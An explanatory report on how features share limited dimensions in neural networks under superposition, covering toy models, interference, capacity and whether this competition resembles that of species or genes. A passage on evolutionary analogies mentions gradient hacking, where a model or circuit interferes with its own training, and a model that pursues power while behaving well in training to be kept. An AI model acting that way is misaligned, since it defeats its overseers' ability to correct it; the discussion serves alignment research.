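# How features compete for representational capacity under superposition, and whether the competition is like that of species or genes

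## What does it mean for features to compete for room?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. In superposition, a network represents more properties of its input, or features, than it has separate dimensions to hold them in. Researchers often describe these features as competing for room in a layer, and some liken training to evolution. Whether the comparison holds depends on what "room" and "competing" mean.

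### A layer as a space, a feature as a direction

If a layer outputs m numbers, they can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow in a space of m dimensions, where m is the layer's width. With m = 2, the arrow lies on a sheet of paper. Language models have far more dimensions than that, but still few compared with what they must represent. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that such a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

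A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". Most of the vocabulary here comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who treated each feature as a direction in the space of activations. When the property is present, it adds an arrow along its direction to the layer's activations, longer or shorter according to how strongly the property is present. When several are present, the arrows add up:

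h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, xᵢ is the value of feature i on this input, and Wᵢ is its direction vector. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, describes Arditi and colleagues' finding that in several publicly released chat models, one direction tracks whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

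Not everything inside a network fits the picture of one direction per feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses language models that represent days and months as points on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, though correlated one-direction features could also produce a circle. One direction per feature is true by construction in the toy models but is a working assumption for trained networks.

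### Why the room runs out

To read a feature back, one measures how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction (the dot product of the two). If two features' directions are perpendicular, their dot product is zero, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. Ideally, all of a layer's feature directions would be perpendicular to each other.

An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, an arrow perpendicular to both a north-pointing arrow and an east-pointing one would have to stick out of the page. The same limit holds in any number of dimensions because no arrow in a mutually perpendicular set can be made by combining the others, and an m-dimensional space has only m independent directions. So if n features each have a direction and n is larger than m, at least two of the directions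 overlap.

Now suppose the sheet has three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −½. If feature 1 has value 1 and the others are absent, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, when they should be 1, 0 and 0. The two errors of −½ are interference, which is the error that one feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and in this case it makes the readings exactly right.

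When features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so ReLU returns half the true value for each of those two features. When all three are present at equal values, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

Interference can also be positive, and then ReLU does not remove it. Levine gives the example of five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when two neighbours are both present with value 1, the reading of each is 1.31.

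A wide layer has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. The number of directions whose dot products all stay below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the layer's width. But some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that for n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products, summed over all ordered pairs of different arrows, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For three arrows in a plane the minimum is 1.5, which evenly spaced arrows reach exactly, since each of the six ordered pairs contributes ¼. Adding a fourth arrow raises the minimum to 4. No arrangement can avoid the extra 2.5, which must appear as interference when some of the features are read. Room in a layer is scarce in this sense.

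The floor applies to arrows of full length, but training can also shorten an arrow. A shorter arrow interferes less with its neighbours and represents its own feature less accurately. The strength of feature i, nᵢ, is the squared length of its direction vector. It is about 1 for a fully represented feature and 0 for one that the network has dropped. (n without a subscript is still the number of features.) Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

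### The loss, and how training reduces it

Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network that has to face this shortage. The network receives a list of n feature values, compresses it to m numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them, reading each feature along its own direction, adding a constant and applying ReLU. If x′ is the rebuilt list, the loss is the average over inputs of

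I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

The loss is the number that training reduces. The factor Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weight the loss gives to errors on that feature. The researchers choose each feature's importance in the experiment. In a real network nobody specifies it, and it would have to stand for how much the network's task depends on the feature.

A sparse feature is one with a small probability p of being active on a given input. Sparsity matters because most of the damage from overlap happens when two features are active at once. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest example, which has one dimension and two equally important features that each take the value 0 or 1. The network can give the whole dimension to feature 1 and always read feature 2 as 0. This is wrong whenever feature 2 is active, for an average loss of p. Alternatively, the network can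 point the two features in opposite directions along the line. It then reads both correctly unless both are active, in which case the features cancel and it misses both, for an average loss of 2p². At p = 0.1 the losses are 0.1 and 0.02, and sharing is better for any p below one half.

Gradient descent finds the weights. At each step it calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient flow idealises this by making the steps infinitely small, which turns training into a differential equation that one can sometimes solve on paper.

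Many training recipes add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. If each step removes one per cent, a direction vector that the loss does nothing to maintain falls to about 37 per cent of its length in a hundred steps, and its strength, which is the square of its length, falls to about 13 per cent. A feature therefore shrinks unless the loss keeps reinforcing it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) identify this risk in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a study of why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. Features that the new task never uses get no support from the loss, so they fade.

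### Three things "competition" could mean

The literature is inconsistent about what competes with what. Masip and colleagues write that "features compete for resources", and note that lengthening one feature's vector takes room from the features it overlaps. In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a theory paper on the geometry of features, features compete for "the same representational directions". In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the model "must choose" which features get dedicated dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use competing forces to mean two terms in an equation, the benefit of representing another feature and the interference that comes with it. All of these phrasings can describe the same overlapping vectors, but they suggest quite different things about what a feature is.

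In ecology, competition is an interaction between organisms that need the same limited resource, such as light or nitrogen. *Resource competition and technological diversity* separates direct interference, where the parties harm each other by their presence, from exploitative competition, where one party's use leaves less for the others. (Elsewhere in this report, "interference" means the overlap of feature directions.) Competition for room in a layer looks most like the exploitative kind. If the ecological reading is right, each feature has something like a growth rate that depends on how much room the others leave, so removing one feature should let its neighbours expand. The number of features that survive should also be linked to the number of distinct resources. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, a single limiting resource goes to whichever species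 can persist at the lowest level of it, while n species can coexist on n resources under uniform conditions, and more than n where conditions vary in space or time.

The genetic reading makes a stronger claim. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, whose shares of the population add up to one, so an allele that leaves more copies than its rivals displaces them. Fitness, an entity's expected success in leaving copies or descendants, here belongs to the allele. An allele usually does well by helping to build a healthy organism, but it doesn't have to. *Genes did misalignment first* (Elmore, 2025), an essay by an evolutionary biologist, describes a stretch of mouse DNA called the t haplotype. A male mouse with one copy passes it to half of his sperm. The t haplotype produces a poison that harms the other half, so it spreads even though the sperm that carry it swim badly. Applied to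 a network, the genetic reading predicts that something in training plays the part of a copy or descendant of a feature, and that some features could gain capacity while making the network worse at its task.

On another reading, features compete only in the sense that training divides a limited capacity among them to minimize a single loss. A town council does something similar when it divides a fixed budget by ranking every request by the same rule. If roads get more, libraries get less, but neither does anything to the other. On this reading, each feature's share should depend only on the importance and sparsity of all the features, the width of the layer, the strength of weight decay, and where training happened to start. No feature could gain capacity through a change that increases the total loss.

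Under all three readings, one feature's growth can come with another's decline. This is the easiest pattern to observe, and because all three allow it, a plot of features rising and falling during training is weak evidence for any one of them. The readings differ on whether a feature has its own growth rate, whether anything gets copied, and whether a feature can grow even when this increases the loss.

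### Why the comparison with evolution matters

People often describe training as a kind of selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's weights, and notes that a biologist could call the negative of the loss "fitness". It also notes the objection that the variation in gradient descent is not random, because the gradient biases it. Fitness in this sense is a property of the complete set of weights. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) applies selection at a lower level, describing gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies beneficial patterns of weights. It also mentions theories of the brain in which single synapses are units of selection, like genes, and calls such ideas relatively speculative.

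Whether the parts of a network have fitness of their own matters to safety researchers. If only the whole network has fitness, a part stays because it helps to lower the loss. If parts have their own fitness, they could conflict with the whole, as the t haplotype does with the mouse, and a low loss would not guarantee that every part serves the task. Elmore connects this with gradient hacking, the theoretical possibility that a model, or some part of it, interferes with its own training. Elmore speculates that some circuits might persist merely because they are hard to overwrite, perhaps because the training signal does not reach them or because disturbing them would raise the loss. The second case is a weak example of conflict, since under the budget reading, too, a circuit would stay if removing it would raise the loss. The first is more interesting because such a circuit could persist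 without helping to lower the loss.

In biology, recombination defends against such conflicts by reshuffling genes in every generation. An allele does not keep the same partners for long, so it does best by contributing to a good organism. Elmore finds no direct counterpart in gradient descent. How much that matters depends on whether neural networks have any selfish parts.

Evolutionary language does not always imply that features compete as genes do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes "cognitive patterns" inside an AI that gain or lose influence through selection, and calls some of them fitter than others. A pattern is fit to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads the training process to keep it. This does not require patterns to be copied or to compete for dimensions. Selection of this kind can still go wrong,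 because a model that pursues power in the long run may behave well in training in order to be kept, and so score as highly as a model with the motives its developers intended.

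## Which features get room, and which are dropped?

Researchers suspected for some years that neural networks store features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues then showed it happening in a network simple enough to check by eye, and most later work on how features gain or lose room starts from that toy network. In symbols, it is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table whose columns are the feature directions. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and it is used to read each feature back along its own direction. The list b holds one constant per feature, called a bias. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss.

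The data are synthetic, and the features have no meaning. On each input, every feature is independently 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The features differ only in importance and, in a few experiments, in how often they are active, so nothing else about a feature can explain why it gets room.

If a feature has no direction, its output is just its bias, and the best value for that bias is the feature's average. If a feature has a direction, a slightly negative bias pushes small false readings below zero, where ReLU removes them, but it also shrinks the true readings a little.

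### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to represent five features of differing importance, and varied how often the features were active. When the features were dense, meaning active on every input, the two most important got perpendicular directions and the other three got none. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, only the least important had no direction. The other four formed two opposed pairs, in which one feature's direction is the negative of the other's. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, all five had directions, arranged as a pentagon.

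The number of features active at once explains most of this. Dense inputs contain all five features, so any overlap causes errors on every input. When each feature is active with probability 0.2, about 26 per cent of inputs contain two or more active features, and at 0.1 only 8 per cent do. Two opposed pairs at right angles have only negative overlaps, so they cause errors only when both members of a pair are active. The pentagon does worse on single-feature inputs because neighbouring directions overlap positively, but it also represents the fifth feature. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, representing the fifth feature reduces the loss by more than the extra interference increases it.

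ReLU is essential here. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the network, which is the same except that it has no ReLU. Adapting earlier results on linear networks, they found that its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − nᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the strength of feature i, the squared length of its direction. The left-hand sum, which they call feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference. To see why a linear network gains nothing from overlap, take two features of importance 1 in a single dimension. The squared dot product of their directions is then n₁n₂, and the loss simplifies to

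1 + (1 − n₁ − n₂)²

This loss never goes below 1, which is also the loss from representing one feature fully and dropping the other, so sharing the dimension can at best match that. If one feature is more important, the loss is lowest when that feature gets the whole dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found the same contrast in a larger experiment. They trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear network always kept the top five, which carry 83 per cent of the total importance. The ReLU network did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it kept more of them, at first by placing them in opposed pairs. The less important of the features it already represented were the first to share dimensions, and in the sparsest runs every feature shared. A network with 80 features and 20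 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example of two features in one dimension extends, with school algebra, to features with unequal importance and values between 0 and 1. The result explains the order in which features start to share a dimension. Feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance r, and each is active with probability p.

One option is to give the whole dimension to feature 1, so that W = [1, 0]. The network then reads feature 1 exactly and always guesses the average of feature 2, which is p/2. The error on feature 2 is its variance. Its average square is p/3 and the square of its average is p²/4, so the cost is

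r(p/3 − p²/4)

The other option is the opposed pair, W = [1, −1] with zero biases. The single activation is x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active, say with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, the readings are 0.4 and 0 and both are too low by 0.3. In general each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the pair costs

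(1 + r)p²/6

The pair is cheaper than dropping feature 2 when

r > 2p/(4 − 5p)

The table's two cost columns are for equally important features (r = 1). The last column gives the importance feature 2 needs to be represented.

| p | Cost of dropping feature 2 | Cost of the opposed pair | Feature 2 shares if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.057 |
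| 0.2 | 0.0567 | 0.0133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.1100 | 0.1200 | never |

When the probability p that a feature is active is small, even a minor feature is worth representing, because the loss from sharing shrinks as p² and the loss from dropping the feature shrinks only as p. For small p, the minor feature needs only about p/2 times the importance of the feature it shares with. Once p passes 4/7 (about 0.57), two equally important features should not share.

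If feature 2 is much more important than feature 1, feature 2 takes the whole dimension and feature 1 is dropped. By symmetry, this happens when r exceeds the reciprocal of the threshold, (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.1, the features share the dimension for any r between 0.057 and 17.5, but at p = 0.5 they share it only for r between 0.67 and 1.5.

Sharing a dimension always increases the error of the feature that was already there. Feature 1 has no error when it has the dimension to itself, but an average error of p²/6 when it shares the dimension with feature 2. Sharing is better overall when the improvement on feature 2 outweighs this added error.

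These thresholds depend on the values features take when active. In Shi and colleagues' setup, on/off features could share for any p below one half, but the network output 0 for a dropped feature. If it output the feature's average instead, the limit would fall to one third. The limit is higher here because values between 0 and 1 usually cancel only partly.

The same rule accounts for the pattern in the 20-feature runs, at least while the network uses only opposed pairs and unshared dimensions. To represent the sixth feature, the network must pair it with one of the top five, and pairing it with the fifth adds the least interference loss. Their importance ratio is 0.7, just above the threshold of 0.67 at p = 0.5, so the pair reduces the total loss. The seventh feature would have to share with the fourth, at a ratio of 0.34, so it is dropped. At p = 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.057, and the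 seventh, eighth and ninth features also get places, opposite the fourth, third and second. The tenth would have to share with the first, at a ratio of 0.04, so the first feature keeps its own dimension and the last eleven are dropped. At p = 0.05 even the first feature shares. The most important features are the last to share as p falls because interference with them adds the most to the loss.

### Where the simple comparison breaks down

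The calculation above compares only three fixed arrangements, not the ones in between. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and checked it by training networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activity from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each setting, leaving out the one with the highest loss. The results fell into three regions, which roughly matched the calculated ones. In one the second feature was dropped, in another it shared the dimension, and in the third it had the dimension to itself. The change from one region to the next looked abrupt. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and in the calculation it occurs where the loss curves of two arrangements cross.

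In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature network exactly for the case without biases. He found that the best weights are often close to one of the three fixed arrangements but not identical to it, and that in places they change smoothly with sparsity. He suggests that this explains why the trained results are blurry near the point where the three regions meet.

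A feature can therefore be partly represented. With p = 0.1, r = 0.05 and no biases, the loss is 0.00167 if feature 2 is dropped and 0.00175 if the two features form a full opposed pair. The loss is lower, at 0.00160, if feature 2's arrow has length 0.6. Feature 2 then has a strength of 0.36, where 0 means dropped and 1 means fully represented.

McGrath also found a "confused feature" regime, which the comparison leaves out. When both features are important and often active, the best weights can be about 0.71 for both, so the two arrows point the same way. Each reading is then the average of the two values, and the features cannot be told apart from the readings. If both features are always active and equally important, the total loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature or opposing the pair. Some of that advantage comes from leaving out the biases, because with a bias the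 network could output the dropped feature's average value, and dropping would also give a loss of 1/12.

Features can also merge because they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent three pairs of features in two dimensions. The members of each pair were always active at the same time, but with unrelated values. When the features were rare, all six had their own directions, arranged in a hexagon. As they became more common, pairs began to collapse into a single direction, which recorded the sum of the two features but lost the difference between them. One pair collapsed when p, the probability that a pair was active, was roughly between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three above about 0.25. By contrast, features that never occur together can point in opposite directions with no damage.

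### A feature's place depends on its neighbours

With more features, the benefit of representing one also depends on the properties of the others. The best arrangement of five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, is a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of just one of these features. When it became more common, the other four arrows moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite arrows, with no direction for the rare feature.

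The rare feature was dropped because it was rare compared with its neighbours. Making room for it required the pentagon, which gives each of the more common features some positive overlap. Its rarity alone was not enough to exclude it, since the pentagon is still the best of these arrangements when all five features are active on only 2 per cent of inputs.

Adding an important feature can also change how a model represents features that the new one never overlaps. If two features have a dimension each and a third is added, the model can place the third opposite one of them, or place the first two opposite each other and give the third its own dimension. If the third is important enough, the latter is better, and the first two must share a dimension although neither has changed.

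### Identical features with different fates

In these examples the dropped feature is less important or less common than the rest, but training can also give room to some features and drop others when all of them are identical. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied six identical features in two dimensions, in the limit of extreme sparsity where each input contains exactly one active feature. They calculated the loss exactly and looked for critical points, arrangements where the gradient is zero and gradient descent therefore does not move.

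Two of these critical points are a hexagon, which represents all six features and has a loss of 0.0482, and a pentagon, which leaves the sixth feature at zero and has a loss of 0.0687. The pentagon's loss falls to 0.0618 if the missing feature's bias equals that feature's average value. Any of the six features could be the missing one, and the loss would be the same.

In the pentagon, the missing feature accounts for 0.0556 of the loss, and the five represented features account for the other 0.0132, or about 0.0026 each. In the hexagon, each of the six features contributes 0.0080. Representing the sixth feature therefore roughly triples the error on each of the other five, but the total loss still falls because the sixth feature's own loss drops by more than theirs rises.

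In this case, a network with the lowest possible loss would have all six features, though training might settle near the pentagon, which leaves one out, for a while or end there. But with thousands of features in a narrow layer, the best arrangement can leave out some of a set of identical features.

### Ten thousand identical features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy network on 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency. Each feature was active with probability p = 0.005, so an input had 50 active features on average. Active values were spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each feature's vector started with length 1 and a random direction.

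In narrow networks, the features split into two groups during training. The represented features had direction vectors of nearly equal length, of order 1, while the vectors of the rest shrank almost to zero. The biases split in the same way. The represented group grew with the network's width until it included every feature, at a critical width of about 350 with these settings. Guo and colleagues call the two regimes partial and full representation.

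The loss shrank the vectors of the dropped features, because shorter vectors interfere less with the others. Weight decay was not the cause, since training did not use it.

Networks that represented only some of the features still used superposition. At every width, they represented more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues show why by starting from a network with m perpendicular features and adding one more, opposite one of them. At p = 0.005, representing the extra feature lowers the loss by about 0.0066, while the rare inputs on which both members of the pair are active raise it by only about 0.00003. The reduction is some 200 times the increase, so stopping at m features is never best when features are this sparse.

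#### The two costs

For each feature, the network can pay for dropping it or for representing it. The cost of dropping one is its variance, which here is

(4/3)p − p² ≈ 0.0066

Width does not come into this, because a dropped feature is wrong in the same way however many dimensions the layer has.

The drawback of representing a feature is that it interferes with others. In a space of m dimensions, two random directions of length 1 have a dot product of about 1/√m in size. When about 50 features are active, a reading of one feature's value contains about 50 small errors of random sign. Their sum has a variance of about 67/m, so when m is 1,000 the typical error is about 0.26, compared with an average true value of 1.

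On any input, almost all the represented features are inactive, and their readings should be zero. A negative bias removes most of their noise, but it also lowers the readings of the active features. The greater the number of inactive features for each active one, the more negative the best bias becomes. This is the source of a logarithm in the result. If Ē is the mean number of active features, and the network represents all n features, Guo and colleagues' formula for the cost per feature in large sparse systems becomes, with these settings,

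(2/3) × p × Ē × ln(n/Ē) / m ≈ 0.88/m

This falls as the layer gets wider. At a width of about 133 it equals the loss from dropping a feature, so it might seem that every feature should be represented at that point.

The actual critical width is twice that. Adding a feature to the represented group brings its own error and also adds noise to the readings of all the others, which raises their error. In Guo and colleagues' formula, the total error of the represented group grows with the square of its size, so adding one more feature raises the total by twice the average error per feature. For large, sparse systems, they find a critical width proportional to Ē ln(n/Ē). For this distribution of values the constant of proportionality is 1, which gives a width of 265. The trained networks needed more, and the formula is only a rough guide at this size. A numerical version of the theory, without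 the large-system limit, matches the trained networks more closely. The dependence on Ē ln(n/Ē) also appears in compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements.

Under the simple formula, a network of width 200 represents about 7,550 features and drops 2,450. Each represented feature has an average error of 0.0033, and each dropped one 0.0066. If the network represented one more feature, that feature's error would fall by half, but the errors of the other 7,550 would rise by 0.0033 in total, which exactly cancels the gain. Only this extra error on the others keeps the feature out, because the loss counts their errors together with its own.

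One can predict how many features will be dropped, but not which ones. When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten different random starts, the loss and the fraction of features represented hardly changed. Because the features are identical, including in importance and frequency, which ones keep a direction can depend only on the random initial directions and the random training inputs.

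#### What happens to the loss

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss is then close to (4/3)Ē/n and falls only slowly as the layer gets wider. Above the critical width, every feature has a direction and all the loss comes from interference. Doubling the width then roughly halves the loss, as Liu, Liu and Gore also reported in language models.

Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the loss in a narrow layer, since twice as many features go unread on each input. In a wide layer, twice as many readings matter and each has about twice as much noise. This would quadruple the loss, but the logarithm in the formula reduces the increase to a factor of about 3.5. The critical width also rises, from 265 to about 460, so a layer that had room for every feature can end up below it without changing size.

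The change at the boundary is more gradual than the abrupt changes in the two-feature network. The fraction of represented features rises smoothly to 1 and stays there, so Guo and colleagues describe the transition as continuous. It is strictly sharp only in the limit of very large systems.

#### When some features are more common than others

Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others while keeping the average number of active features fixed. Feature i was active with probability proportional to 1/i^ε, so all features are equally common at ε = 0, and frequency falls more steeply with i as ε increases. At ε = 0.2, the most common of the 10,000 features is about six times as common as the rarest. In narrow layers, the common features were more likely to get room, and rarer ones also got room as the width grew.

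Uneven frequencies raised the critical width, because the last features to be represented are rarer than average and dropping them adds little to the loss. Uneven frequencies also lowered the loss, because common features took up more of the available space and had less interference. Among represented features, the common ones had more room but slightly shorter arrows than the rarer ones, and their biases were closer to zero. They have less interference to remove, so they need a less negative bias and less extra length to make up for it.

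Represented and dropped features are clearly separated only up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2, with one feature active on average, the two groups merge even in narrow layers, and the lengths of their direction vectors decline continuously from the most common features to the rarest.

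## By what rule is the room divided?

The toy networks give some features a whole dimension, others a share of one, and others nothing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured these shares and worked out what determines them in the best possible arrangement. Their measure is capacity, the fraction of one dimension that a feature occupies:

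Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the square of feature i's strength. The denominator is the same number plus the squared overlaps between feature i and every other feature. A feature perpendicular to all the others therefore has a capacity of 1, and every overlap lowers it. For a dropped feature the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

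The raw reading of feature i, before the bias and ReLU, contains feature i's own value plus interference from the other features. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, feature i's capacity is also the fraction of that reading's variance that comes from feature i itself. This fraction is ½ for each member of an opposed pair, ⅔ for each of three arrows at 120 degrees, and ⅖ for each arrow in a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity as "feature dimensionality", and its values in their trained networks often clustered at these fractions.

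Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes only the geometry of the arrows. It does not measure how accurately a network reads a feature, or whether later layers use it. For example, ReLU reads a lone feature in the 120-degree arrangement exactly, although the feature's capacity is only ⅔.

### Why the total cannot exceed the width

In a layer of width m, the capacities add up to at most m. The triangle's three shares of ⅔ and the pentagon's five shares of ⅖ both add up to 2, so each arrangement uses all the capacity of the plane. Two arrows of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart each have a capacity of 0.8, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension unused.

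The proof by Scherlis and colleagues starts by taking the dot products of each feature's arrow with all n arrows, including itself. For feature i, these n numbers are the coordinates of a new arrow in a space with one axis per feature. The capacity of feature i is the squared cosine of the angle between this new arrow and axis i.

The new arrows all come from arrows in m dimensions, so they lie in a flat region of at most m dimensions within the larger space. An arrow in this region makes the smallest angle with axis i when it points along the axis's shadow on the region. The squared cosine of that angle equals the squared length of the shadow, so feature i's capacity can't exceed the squared length of that shadow.

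We can choose m perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span the region. The squared shadow of axis i is the sum of the squares of the arrows' i-th coordinates. Summing over all the axes counts every squared coordinate of every arrow once. Each arrow's squared coordinates add up to 1, so the squared shadows add up to m.

The smallest example is an opposed pair of features in one dimension. Their lists are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on the same line in the plane. The line is at 45 degrees to both axes, so each feature has capacity ½ and the total is 1.

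### A price for capacity

The marginal value of capacity for a feature is the rate at which the total loss falls as that feature gains capacity. Suppose features A and B each have part of a dimension, and the marginal value is 6 for A and 4 for B. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from B to A then lowers the total loss by about 0.02, so the original division was not the best one. If no such move can help, every partly represented feature must have the same marginal value.

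The marginal value of a feature at either limit can differ from this common value. It may be higher for a feature that already has a full dimension, because its capacity cannot increase, and lower for a feature with no capacity, because its capacity cannot decrease.

A feature gets capacity up to the point where a little more would reduce the loss at a rate below the common value. It gets a whole dimension if even the last sliver reduces the loss at a higher rate, and nothing if even the first sliver reduces it at a lower rate. The common value is also the rate at which the loss would fall if the layer had slightly more room. It depends on the layer's width and on all the features together. Whether it implies anything like a planner or a market is a separate question.

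This rule assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss, and that the arrows can be arranged to achieve any division in which each share is between 0 and 1 and the total is m. Scherlis and colleagues proved the second assumption for their definition of capacity. One step of the proof starts from a working arrangement and rotates one feature's arrow together with an empty column of the table W, which splits that feature's capacity between the two features in any ratio. The rule describes the lowest loss, which training may not reach.

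### Diminishing and increasing returns

A division of capacity that equalizes marginal values can be good or bad. If each extra unit of capacity given to a feature adds less value than the last, it is better to share capacity among features. If each extra unit adds more value than the last, an equal split is the worst choice, and it is better to give one feature all the capacity.

To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that they could solve exactly. Its features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It compresses them to m numbers as before, then squares each number and adds up the squares and a constant. Its task is to output v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. (Here importance is a coefficient in the target, not a weight on errors, and a fully represented feature has strength vᵢ instead of 1.) The average squared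 error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The kurtosis of the features, k, is here the average of xᵢ⁴. It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly on both sides of zero, k is 1.8/p, so sparser features have higher kurtosis.

This loss has the same two parts as the loss for Elhage and colleagues' linear network, and it is exactly twice theirs when k is 3 and every importance is 1. A higher k puts more weight on getting each feature's strength right and relatively less on avoiding overlap.

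The definition of capacity implies that feature i's squared overlaps with all the other features add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². The loss is therefore a sum with one term per feature, and each term contains only that feature's importance, strength and capacity. Features affect one another only by drawing on the same total capacity. This requires the features to be independent, because correlations would add terms that link particular features.

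Once each strength takes its best value for a given capacity, the loss left on feature i is

2(k − 1)(1 − Cᵢ)vᵢ² / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

The table gives this loss for a feature of importance 1. If active values are evenly spread, the three columns correspond to features active on 100, 60 and about 16 per cent of inputs.

| Capacity | Loss at k = 1.8 | Loss at k = 3 | Loss at k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
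| 0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 11, the first half of a dimension removes 8.33 of a feature's loss and the second half removes 1.67. Two such features that split one dimension equally therefore have a combined loss of 3.33, compared with 10 if one feature gets the whole dimension. At k = 1.8, the second half removes more loss than the first, so an equal split leaves a combined loss of 1.14, compared with 0.80 if one feature gets the whole dimension.

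At k = 3 every unit of capacity is worth the same, so any division between equally important features that uses all the capacity is equally good. The same is true for two equally important features in the linear network of Elhage and colleagues.

So k = 3 is the boundary in this model. Above it, the best arrangement can include partly represented features. At or below it, the network can do no better than to give each of the m most important features its own dimension.

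### Five features in three dimensions

In this model the marginal value of capacity for feature i is 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². Equal marginal values therefore mean that the ratio of strength to capacity is the same for every partly represented feature. Scherlis and colleagues call this ratio λ, so the price, in units of loss, is 2λ². For k above 3, the capacities are

Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets a full dimension if its importance is above λ, and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). For very sparse features, the formula approaches vᵢ/λ, so capacity is proportional to importance until it reaches 1.

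If five features with importances 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0.2 share three dimensions, and k = 11, the formula becomes 1.25vᵢ/λ − 0.25. Suppose the two most important features get a dimension each and the least important gets none. The two features of importance 1 then get 0.5 each, which makes λ equal to 1.67. This solution is consistent because 4 and 2 are above 1.67, while 0.2 is below 0.33, the importance at which the formula gives zero.

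The cutoff for marginal value is 2 × 1.67², or about 5.6. The marginal value of capacity is 32 for the most important feature and 8 for the next, and both already have all they can use. For the least important feature, even the first bit of capacity has a marginal value of only 2, so it gets none.

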